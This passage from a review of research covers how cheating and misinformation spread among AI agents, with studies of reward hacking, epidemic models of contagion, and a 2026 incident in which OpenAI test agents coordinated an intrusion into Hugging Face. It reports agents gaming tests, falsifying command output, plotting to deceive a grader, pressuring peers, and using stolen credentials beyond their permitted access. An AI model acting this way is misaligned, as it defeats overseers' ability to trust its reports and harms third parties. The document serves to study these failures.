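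A colleague's cheat may matter more because it brings the option to mind or makes it look ordinary than because it teaches a method. Writing a test's expected answer into a program is a simple trick that these models surely know. This would help explain why 48 of 84 agents copied cheats written by other agents and only 11 of 84 copied cheats written by the experimenters, although the two sets of code may also have differed in quality.

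Approval from the system's label affected how many agents cheated, but approval from a colleague did not. When the cheater endorsed its own cheat in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the endorsement.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a purchasing task, where twelve models chose between cheap suppliers and ones that met an environmental rule. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two models. A manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. News that a peer had been fined often raised compliance, in one model from 8% to 92%. These agents seem to have treated a peer's experience mainly as evidence of how the authorities would react.

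Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, also found that agents responded more to claimed authority than to peers. Three frontier models worked on software repairs with a test that no correct code could pass. In some runs, they learned that another agent had edited the protected test and that the edit had either gone unpunished or been reversed as a violation. None of them edited the test in about 100 such runs. When a forged message claimed that a human had authorised the edit, they made three edits in 52 runs.

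Zhang's result is weaker evidence against contagion than it first appears. The agents read a one-sentence report of the peer's act and saw no code. In most runs they were also told never to treat a peer's behaviour as authorisation. Zhang counted only edits to the test file, which would have missed the main kind of cheating in Vaid's experiments, where agents wrote the expected answer into their own programs.

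### Colleagues who only talk about cheating

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested differential association, a theory from criminology that people learn from others both how to break rules and how to justify it. The theory is hard to test on people because they choose their friends, but the researchers could assign colleagues to AI agents at random.

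The researchers formed 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model and a scripted fourth member. Each agent had its own coding task, in which one of five tests contradicted the instructions. In the team chat, the fourth member either said that it had written in the expected answer and that everyone did this, said that it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or stayed silent. Across seven models, 62.9% of agents cheated with a silent colleague, 66.2% with a cheating one and 55.7% with an honest one. Both effects were statistically clear after they adjusted for model and task.

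The averages combine models that behaved very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rate rose from 78% to 98% after the cheater's message and fell to 45% after the honest one. The Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. Sol had usually written in the expected answer before its first test run, and it submitted its work without opening the chat, so a colleague's message could not influence it.

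Agents also picked up the justification. Of those that cheated after the cheater's message, 13.7% called cheating normal or standard practice, compared with 3.4% of those that cheated with a silent colleague. Some described it as "the team norm", although the only evidence was a single message.

However, Ozer and colleagues found no clear contagion among the three ordinary agents in each team. They had little chance to find any, because agents had instructions not to discuss their tasks and only 60 of 1,260 posted anything. Even for the DeepSeek agents, which posted the most, the comparison was small. Of the 46 that had read a colleague's post, 30 cheated, as did 15 of the 25 that hadn't.

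This doesn't contradict Vaid's much larger effects, because the two designs differ in several ways.

- Vaid's agents saw a colleague's code for the same problem. Ozer and colleagues gave each agent a different problem, and the scripted colleague only described what it had done.
- Vaid's record often showed that the system had accepted the cheat. The cheater in the chat had nobody's approval but its own.
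- Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone, so there was plenty of room for an increase. Ozer and colleagues' agents already cheated in most runs without any example.

The high starting rate is probably due to the instructions. Ozer and colleagues told the agent that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, much like the sentence that increased cheating in Vaid's experiments. They also told it that it had already failed three times, and they forbade only changes to the test file.

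### Reviewers, warnings and honest colleagues

If approval encourages copying, a better reviewer might stop it. Vaid replaced the automatic labels with a reviewer agent that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Each cheat stayed in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", where another agent saw it. In 59 of the 172 cases, that agent cheated too. Some would have done so anyway, since agents that saw no cheat still cheated 6% or 44% of the time, depending on their instructions. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

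Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat and 2 after two. In their warnings, the honest agents named the faulty test and repeated the rule. If the system had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

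The form of the warning also mattered. When an honest agent left an "abort" note above its own code in the record, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note. An agent that skims the record for something that works may take little notice of a colleague that gave up. The honest agent in Ozer and colleagues' study may have had more influence because its message described an acceptable way to finish.

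Agents that report a colleague's cheating to the user don't always confront the cheater. In an experiment by Ozer et al., the two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports to the user, while the other models did so in at most 20%. Only two agents, both running Claude, used the chat to urge the cheater to tell its own user. If only the user hears about the cheating, other agents can keep copying it until the user steps in.

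Agents have also reported cheating when no colleague was scripted to cheat. Paglieri and colleagues (2026) studied large groups of research agents in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to Zhang's summary, exploitative strategies spread through the agents' shared infrastructure, while other agents independently began to report them and enforce norms. Vaid adds that the agents who reported a cheat had no tools to stop it from spreading, and suggests letting honest agents reverse an acceptance.

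Agents that refuse to take part in misconduct can also lose their influence. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on twelve tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical rules. The teams did better on the business goals but broke the rules more. When some members of a consulting team refused, the others stopped emailing them and continued the work. For Claude Opus 4.1, refusals by single agents explained only about a fifth of the difference in ethics between single agents and teams, so teams also wrote less ethical proposals when nobody refused. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the division of work, since an agent with a narrow job can overlook a rule that covers the whole task.

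### Why studies disagree about which models copy

In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the reverse. Claude Opus 4.7 copied often, and GPT-5.5 almost never did.

Hu and colleagues trained small open models on coding problems with a flawed automatic check until the models learned to cheat. They then had other agents write code for new problems, giving them up to ten of the cheaters' passing submissions from other problems as references. They counted a submission as a cheat if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the flawed check and failed a strict one.

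The table gives Hu and colleagues' rates with ten references from their most influential cheater, alongside results from Vaid and from Ozer and colleagues.

| Study and exposure | Claude models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, first attempt | Opus 4.7: 85%; Opus 5: 17% | GPT-5.5: 0.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, revising after a failed first attempt | Opus 4.7: 18%; Opus 5: 44% | GPT-5.5: 25% |
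| Vaid, accepted cheat in the record | Opus 5.5: 0% | GPT-5.6 Terra: 58%; GPT-4.1: 86%; GPT-5.6 Luna: 96% |
| Ozer and colleagues, colleague admits cheating | Opus 5.5: 0%; Sonnet 5.5: 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 100%, with or without the message |

The order changes even within Hu and colleagues' study. GPT-5.5 rarely cheated on its first attempt but often did after seeing that its code had failed. The second row includes only runs in which the first attempt failed the check. This excludes the many problems Opus 4.7 had already passed by cheating, so its apparent improvement in that row may reflect which runs remained. The results in that row also varied a lot between repetitions.

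The tasks also differed, because Vaid's agents could pass only by cheating, while Hu and colleagues' problems had honest solutions, so a strong programmer didn't need to cheat. The most copied trick in Hu and colleagues' study was a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes. It resembles a normal part of a test setup, so some agents may have copied it without recognising what it did. When the trick was instead a bare command that ended the test early, Opus 4.7's rate fell from 85% to 19%.

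Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate can also mean a model couldn't recognise or use the trick. That can't explain Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's study, because the model identified the faulty test every time. But the two studies had no models in common, so they can't establish whether one company's models are generally more resistant than another's.

Hu and colleagues also found that cheating can spread without agents copying code directly. When a model trained to cheat wrote plans for other agents, every model they tested as a coder produced some cheats, compared with almost none under an honest planner. On hard problems, cheating sometimes continued through a chain of agents after the original cheater had left. Across nine chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, comments justifying the cheating became more common and more persuasive. An agent can also help cheating spread without cheating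 itself. Several coordinating agents gave more work to the cheater than to an honest version of the same model because the cheater's record of passing tests looked better.

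## How far does an error spread, and can epidemic models predict it?

Cheating reached about 30% of the agents in Vaid's 256-agent networks, but in a small team a false claim can reach everyone. Xie and colleagues showed this with a false notice that a data source had moved. They put the notice in one agent's system prompt in each of six frameworks, then counted how many agents adopted it.

The teams had three or four agents each. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had adopted it. How the notice spread depended on the topology. In chains, agents adopted it one at a time. In stars, adoption jumped once the hub had adopted the notice, and in meshes the notice reached every agent within about three steps.

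These results probably overstate the risk from an ordinary mistake, because a system prompt carries more authority than another agent's message. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages. Plainly worded claims rarely affected the final result, but claims presented as company policy corrupted it in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

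Coverage also depended on which agent received the notice first. In the two star frameworks, it reached 100% when the hub was first, but only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when a worker was. If these figures are shares of a four-agent team, a single worker adopting the notice would produce 25%, so the worker that received it must often have failed to repeat it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a hub rejects a false claim that a worker passes on.

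### A model with two rates

Xie and colleagues describe this spread with a model from epidemiology. In each round, every neighbour that has adopted the claim converts a reader with probability b, and an agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability d. The recovery rate d covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks.

If s(t) is the probability that an agent has adopted the claim at round t, and s₁(t), s₂(t) and so on are the probabilities for the agents it reads, then

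s(t + 1) = s(t)(1 − d) + (1 − s(t)) × [1 − (1 − b·s₁(t))(1 − b·s₂(t))…].

This has the same form as the earlier formula for errors in a chain, with d as the repair rate, but the chance of a new error now depends on how many neighbours already hold the error. The product in the square brackets is the chance that no neighbour converts the agent. For example, if b is 0.1 and an agent reads five neighbours that have all adopted the claim, the chance that none of them converts it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it adopts the claim with probability 41%.

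When almost no agents have adopted the claim, the formula simplifies, and an agent's chance of adopting it is roughly b times the sum of its neighbours' probabilities of having adopted it. Whether the claim spreads from a few initial agents depends on b, d and how well the network connects its agents.

The relevant measure of connection is the network's spectral radius, the factor by which the number of routes a message could take grows, on average, with each extra step. Routes that return to the same agent count too. In a mesh of six agents, every agent can pass the message to five others, so the radius is 5. In a star with a hub and five workers that exchange messages in both directions, the hub can send to all five workers, but each worker can only reply to the hub. Two steps multiply the number of routes by five, so the radius is an average of √5 per step, or about 2.24.

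In each early round, the expected number of adopters changes by a factor that settles at

(1 − d) + b × spectral radius.

A small seed therefore grows when b times the spectral radius exceeds d. Suppose the same six agents are arranged as a mesh or a star, with b at 0.1 and d at 0.3. In the mesh, the error is multiplied by 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 each round, so it grows by 20%. In the star, it is multiplied by 0.7 + 0.22 = 0.92, so it shrinks by about 8%.

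An error can still spread for a while in a system below the threshold. If the star's hub adopts the claim first, it has five chances to convert a worker in the first round, and the expected number of adopters rises from 1 to 1.2 before it falls. If a worker adopts the claim first, the expected number drops to 0.8 straight away.

### Where the threshold misleads

In a one-way chain, every route ends at the last agent, so the spectral radius is zero. Under the rule, a seed can then never grow if there is any recovery. But when Xie and colleagues fitted their model to a five-agent chain, they got b = 0.92, and coverage reached 92%. At that rate, with one attempt per link, an error survives five hops with probability 0.92⁵, or about 66%. An error can't keep multiplying in a chain because nothing flows back, but it only has to reach the end once to spoil the final answer. The full formula describes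 this correctly, and only the shortcut based on the spectral radius fails.

The second difficulty is that the fitted recovery rates are close to zero, ranging from 0 to 0.025 in tests with five agents and from 0 to 0.02 in attacks on the six frameworks. If the recovery rate d is zero, any positive b exceeds the threshold in every star and mesh, so the rule can't distinguish a fragile system from a sturdy one.

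Xie and colleagues propose measuring risk as b times the radius, divided by d, but small errors in d also change this ratio a lot. The ratio is about 540 in their fit to one set of AutoGen runs and about 8 in their fit to another. When d is tiny, they recommend relying on b times the radius minus d instead. They describe the measure as a heuristic that nobody has calibrated to predict risk.

Recovery rates were low partly because the five-agent tests tracked a random codeword, which gave agents nothing to disagree with, and each run lasted only five rounds. But recovery can also be rare when the content is harmful. *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the study of planted text that passes between assistants in shared documents, followed 1,473 cases in which an assistant had stored the planted goal. Nearly all the assistants still had it up to 15 time steps later.

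Being far above the threshold doesn't mean that an error will reach every agent, either. The fitted rates for CrewAI put it at about 19 times the threshold, yet only 42% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with nearly all attacks on LangGraph.

### How many others does one agent affect?

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects. Wu and colleagues calculate it as the number of contacts, meaning agents that receive an affected agent's output before it recovers or is isolated, times the probability p that each contact adopts the improper strategy and passes it on. An outbreak can grow if R is above one, which requires more than 1/p contacts per affected agent. If p is 50%, three contacts are enough. If p is 5%, it takes more than 20, which is easy to reach when all the agents read the same message board.

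If R is below one, an outbreak reaches 1/(1 − R) agents on average, including the first. That is two agents when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9, so a system just below the threshold can still have sizeable outbreaks. Above the threshold, an outbreak can die out by chance. If the first agent has ten contacts and each adopts the strategy with probability 0.2, R is 2, but there is an 11% chance that none of them adopts it.

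Wu and colleagues also give a version for systems that mix several models. Suppose each affected agent running model A affects two agents running model B, each affected B agent affects 0.6 A agents on average, and neither affects agents running its own model. The spread would stop in a system that used only one of the models, but it can continue in the mixed system because each affected A agent leads to an average of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 new affected A agents after two steps.

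The harm rates of 40% to 95% that Wu and colleagues measured are not enough to calculate R, because their benchmark did not measure onward spread or numbers of contacts. They conclude that R must be estimated separately for each deployment and warn that repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can also shift the threshold.

### When copying is nearly automatic

Gu and colleagues had an easier case to model, because their software paired agents at random and copied the altered image automatically. If c(t) is the share of agents carrying the image, b the chance that a carrier passes it on when it is the one asking the question, and d the chance that a carrier loses it, then

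c(t + 1) = c(t) + ½·b·c(t)(1 − c(t)) − d·c(t).

The equation includes the ½ because an agent asks the question in only half of its conversations. The image spreads from a small start only if b is more than twice d, and the share of carriers then levels off at 1 − 2d/b. For example, if b is 0.8 and d is 0.1, 75% of the agents end up carrying the image. With the same d, the image disappears if b is 0.2 or less.

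Early growth is exponential, so the time needed to reach most agents grows with the logarithm of their number. If every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

The equation matches the experiments well. With one carrier among 256 agents, perfect transmission and no recovery, it predicts that 83% of agents will be carriers in round 16. In the experiments with the larger albums, 78% to 90% of agents were writing the harmful sentence by then. Few systems fit the equation's assumptions so closely, since agents normally choose what to pass on and don't meet at random.

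### Reproduction numbers from shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* estimated R in a more realistic simulation. The simulation had three communities of 30 people, and each person had their own assistant. Three assistants in each community received planted documents. Each of four models ran once in each community.

| Model | Assistants infected by step 15 | R for those assistants | R for steps 16–30 | Share of assistants reached |
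|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% |

R was above one at first in every case and fell as fewer uninfected assistants remained. The early values come from only 19 to 30 assistants per model. Kimi had the highest early R, but it would be about 1.4 without a single assistant that infected 19 others. Kimi also reached fewer assistants than two of the other models, so these early values are a poor guide to final reach.

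Infected assistants varied widely around the average. Across all runs, 53% of them infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Documents also kept spreading the planted text after their authors had finished with them. One document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have stopped that document from infecting others.

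The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. An exponential curve would forecast this poorly, because growth depended on how often people exchanged documents. In the 36 smaller communities that made up the main test, no measure of the network's structure predicted how far the text spread, and with the models pooled, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.07. But the networks were all connected random graphs in which the first assistant could eventually reach every other, so this test is little evidence about stars or chains.

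### How many links are safe?

Removing links between agents would limit the spread of errors, but agents need links to compare answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, consider both effects together. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its neighbours. If the answers are independent, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours for its vote to be right 90% of the time.

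Errors can also spread along each link. In the example, an affected agent exposes each neighbour to its error 0.12 times on average before someone corrects it. If an exposed agent adopts the error with probability q, then R is 0.12 × q × the number of neighbours.

| Chance q of adopting an error | Neighbours at which R reaches 1 | Numbers of neighbours that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50, more than the network has | 16 to 31 |
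| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | None |

The safe range is probably narrower in practice. Models share many errors, so extra neighbours improve accuracy less than the calculation assumes. If the errors are similar enough, adding neighbours may never be enough to reach the target.

The upper limit assumes that each new link adds exposure. This is true of a shared conversation, where every extra reader sees the whole message. If each agent instead has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours, adding links weakens each link but doesn't change R.

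Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents, with 500 runs per setting. In a network this small, outbreaks became gradually more likely as R rose, with no sharp change at the threshold. When q was 1/3, an error reached at least seven agents in 5% of runs with R at 0.64 and in 20% with R at 1.2.

They also tested six agents running xAI's grok-4.3. When the first agent had two neighbours, 0.67 of them on average adopted a false claim directly from it. This rose to 1.33 with four neighbours and 1.67 with five, so exactly one third of exposed neighbours adopted the claim each time.

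That regularity comes from the design. The experimenters told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbour's report were, and the agents followed those numbers in all 420 decisions. The neighbour's report always had a reliability of 0.80, and only two of the six agents had a weaker source, so only those two could adopt the false claim. In a subset of tasks that continued until the spread stopped, the claim reached a third of the other agents, whether agents had four or five neighbours. The first agent affected more than one other on average, but soon no agents were left that could adopt the claim.

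### Does each exposure count separately?

Xie and colleagues' model treats every exposure as a separate chance to convert an agent, which implies that the first endorsement of a claim has the largest effect and each later one adds a little less. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured how likely the agent was to accept it too. The likelihood instead followed an S-shaped curve, rising little with the first few endorsements and steeply with the next few.

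The number of endorsements an agent needed before accepting a claim depended on who gave them and on the agent's persona. A plausible forecast needed three endorsements from experts to have an even chance of acceptance, but more than nine from unreliable peers. An agent with a credulous persona accepted claims after one endorsement, while a sceptical one never did.

An S-shaped response changes which networks spread errors most easily. Tightly knit groups slow an error down if each exposure counts separately, because carriers keep exposing the same agents. But if agents need several endorsements before they accept a claim, these groups help the error spread, because their members can hear it from several neighbors. In simulations with 30 agents, claims of borderline plausibility reached 67% of agents in a clustered network and 43% in a random network with the same number of links.

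The S-shaped response also makes R less useful, because several seeds together may spread an error that a single seed would not. Under the same conditions, some of Banerjee and Moghaddas' runs ended with nearly universal acceptance and others with very little. Once the agents agreed, their agreement lasted even after the experimenters removed the permanent believers who had started it. Removing the source of an error may therefore not reverse its spread.

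Other evidence favours models in which each exposure acts separately. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) modelled the spread of alarm through a simulated evacuation shelter, and adding a threshold effect didn't improve the fit. In the large communities of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, excluding assistants that started with a planted document, 90% of those infected caught it from the first infected document they saw. The type of content may explain the difference. One exposure can be enough if an agent treats a text as an instruction, while an agent that weighs a claim against its own beliefs may look for further support. The S-shaped results also come from two small models that gave one-word answers without reading any arguments.

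### Agents and messages that differ

Using a single value of b also treats agents as interchangeable, which is doubtful given the contrast between hubs and workers. Xie and colleagues fitted b at 0.47, with no recovery, for attacks on LangGraph. At that rate, a hub that read one misinformed worker would have a 72% chance of adopting the claim within two rounds, and would then pass it to every other agent. That is hard to reconcile with coverage of 9.7% after seeding a worker. Hubs probably influence workers more than workers influence hubs, since only the hub gives instructions.

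Some agents are also consistently harder to convert. One GPT-5.6 Luna assistant in *Share-Borne AI Virus* read six infected documents without adopting the planted goal. In the study's smaller communities, Luna assistants adopted it after 69% of such exposures. If each exposure had independently carried a 69% risk, the chance of resisting all six would be below one in a thousand. An epidemic model that gives every agent the average risk tends to overestimate how many are eventually converted, because resistant agents stay unconverted despite repeated exposure.

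The models also assume that the message stays the same. In the virus chains of Papadopoulos and colleagues, however, some messages kept spreading after losing their original meaning, so a value of b measured on the first version may not apply to later ones. An agent can also pick up a behaviour without meeting a carrier. In Vaid's experiments, some agents cheated after seeing honest colleagues fail.

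### Fits and predictions

Fitting a curve to an outbreak afterwards is weak evidence that the model could have predicted it. In their five-agent tests, Xie and colleagues chose the rates b and d to match four points on each curve and also took the starting value from the observed data. The typical error was 3 to 7 percentage points for the meaningless codeword and about 17 points for real attacks on the six frameworks, even though they fitted the rates to those same attacks.

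*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* reports similar problems. Very different pairs of infection and recovery rates fitted a run about equally well, although the ratio between the two rates varied less. No single pair could reproduce both phases of the spread of alarm.

Some studies have made partial predictions. Yu and colleagues used measurements of single agents to predict fairly well which errors would disturb a workflow most, but could not predict by how much. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, results from communities of up to 12 assistants implied that the planted text could survive many more hops than those communities allowed. The text then reached up to eight hops in communities of 30, which agrees with the projection. However, it had more chances to spread there, because each community started with three planted documents instead of one.

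The strongest prediction so far comes from Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They simulated 1,000 agents, all using the small model Mistral 7B, that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Before predicting an outbreak, the researchers asked single agents the same question, varying the number of contacts and how many of them had shared the post. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of these numbers, for each of four posts.

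An agent could get another chance to share each time more of its contacts shared. The prediction accounts for this by multiplying together the probabilities that the agent declines at each chance. If an agent shares with probability 0.1 after one contact has shared and 0.3 after a second has, the probability that it has shared after both chances is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.37.

With these measurements, Baumann and Starnini predicted how far each post would spread through three kinds of network, without further calls to the model. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the fraction of agents that had to share a post at the start for it to suddenly spread to most agents. On a sparse network, a post about gun rights jumped to about 73% of agents once the initial sharers made up 1.6%, while the reach of the other three posts grew gradually. Two posts spread slightly earlier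 than predicted.

The prediction had to account for the number of an agent's contacts who had shared a post as well as the fraction. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared with a probability of 20% to 94%, depending on the post. On networks where a few agents have very many contacts, a simpler model that used only the fraction wrongly predicted that a post would take over from almost any initial group of sharers. In the full simulations, however, 6% to 15% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the network.

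This finding also affects how widely Banerjee and Moghaddas's clustering result applies, because their simulation rescaled each agent's number of believing neighbours to a count out of ten. An agent with two believers among its four neighbours read that five of its ten peers had accepted the claim, and it might have responded differently to "two of four".

Baumann and Starnini point out that a close match was unsurprising because they had measured everything the agents responded to. Their agents had no memory of earlier decisions, saw only the post and two numbers, and answered yes or no. In a working team, an agent may remember why it rejected a claim, read a new argument for it or rewrite it before passing it on. A developer would have to measure each of these effects too, and the number of combinations to test would grow quickly.

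## Has harmful spread between agents happened outside experiments?

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a security test communicated through an improvised message board, although they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planned for the agents to attack a real company.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their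 text. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes sided with the agent they were reading about, so the counts below are less certain than the main events.

### From a request for help to an attack

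In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible, which the test's developers did not intend. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and let many of them run for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

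Each agent had its own workspace, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used a folder name in that store to ask for help. Other agents found the message and replied the same way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way, so they set up joint projects to deceive the grader. These projects led to the attack, because agents hoped to find information about the grader at Hugging Face.

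On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it. A third dropped its own project, posted an alert and created a place on the board to organise the work. By that afternoon, most of the board's traffic was about the attack.

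According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

Activity had already dropped by the time Hugging Face acted. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The drop is therefore not evidence that the agents decided to stop.

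### A false belief behind the attack

Hundreds of agents worked for several days to deceive a grader that they wrongly believed existed. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Agents could have formed this belief independently, because they got it from reading the paper that describes the test, and their instructions also said that other approaches would fail. But they also passed it to each other. When a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, the founder sent it a file of notes and told it that the grader was strict about how agents got their flags. The new agent later coordinated hundreds of agents in projects to get around the imagined check.

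Agents on the board corrected some other mistakes. Their workspaces occasionally reset without warning, and an early theory was that a memory shortage caused this. Agents dropped that theory when others reported resets without any shortage. They also quickly rejected one agent's forecast of the next reset after it proved wrong, although a later false forecast persuaded some agents to hurry their plans.

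Feedback probably explains the difference. Resets kept happening, so new evidence soon contradicted a wrong theory about them. But an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others whether it had passed. Some agents left scripts to report on the grading, but the most informative result that the investigators could confirm showed only the start of the grading command. The belief in a strict grader therefore persisted, as mistakes do in a chain of agents when nothing exposes them.

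### Why agents joined

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. The share rose rapidly from about 20% after an agent confirmed that the extraction method worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
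|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are right, nearly all the agents thought the attack might help with their own task, and only a minority mentioned other agents. But the board may have had more influence than the table shows, because agents could have learned from it that Hugging Face was worth searching. Some thought part of the grader might run there.

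Agents also justified the attack by pointing to other agents' behaviour. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Vaid's experiments, agents were most likely to copy a cheat that the system had accepted. In this case, no human or automatic check had approved the attack, but some agents treated the board itself as an authority.

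That authority came partly from agents that handed out work. The newcomer with the founder's notes sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some coordinators recruited agents to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks, and pressured those that hesitated. One recruit reasoned "We should obey collective", later tried to delay, and seems to have gone ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise.

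Restraint occasionally spread by the same route. An agent that had found access to an email account asked the board whether it should write to a dataset's owner. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out. Such cases were rare. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

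### Copying, coincidence and selection

Agents used one another's discoveries. OpenAI reported that a GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read protected data. Discoveries could also outlast the agents that made them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the software store.

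At least three agents seem to have independently found ways to falsify the recorded output of their own commands, but few others adopted their methods. Another agent then posted a ready-to-use version on the afternoon of 9 July. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had falsified some output, and the number eventually reached 96. Most of this growth probably came from agents sharing the method, and making it ready to use may have contributed more to its spread than discovering it did.

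It is harder to show that agents became willing to attack because others were attacking. Nearly all of them ran the same model, so they could have made the same choice for the same reasons. They also had a shared history. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving one another notes in the software store during training since May, and that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Two groups could therefore start message boards without either copying the other. This seems to have happened on 8 July, when the founder of the main board started it without knowing that agents had already been using a different one for about five hours.

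The board's mailboxes arose through both independent invention and copying. On 9 July, an agent created a folder for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within seven minutes another agent had inspected it, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made its own. This is the earliest clear case of copying the investigators found, because the transcript shows what the agent read, what it concluded and what it did next. From the folders alone, it might look as if each agent had copied the one before.

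Selection also affects how to interpret the 90% joining rate. By OpenAI's count, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. The board therefore attracted agents that were stuck and kept trying, and many were already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson had suspected this before the investigators published their findings, and suggested that the group's example may have helped agents justify what they were already doing.

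The test also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding its products' system prompt and software could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how an ordinary agent would respond to another agent's misconduct.

Selection explains the timing less well. Hundreds of agents that were already on the board, working on other projects, switched to the attack within hours of one posted result, though their tasks hadn't become any harder. The post must have changed what many of them did, but perhaps only by pointing out an opportunity that they would have taken on their own. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that messages from peers caused agents to deviate from their goal. That is plausible, but neither investigation reports a comparison that would establish it.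 The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied came from agents that had contact with the board, so they don't show how often equally stuck agents attacked other companies without it.

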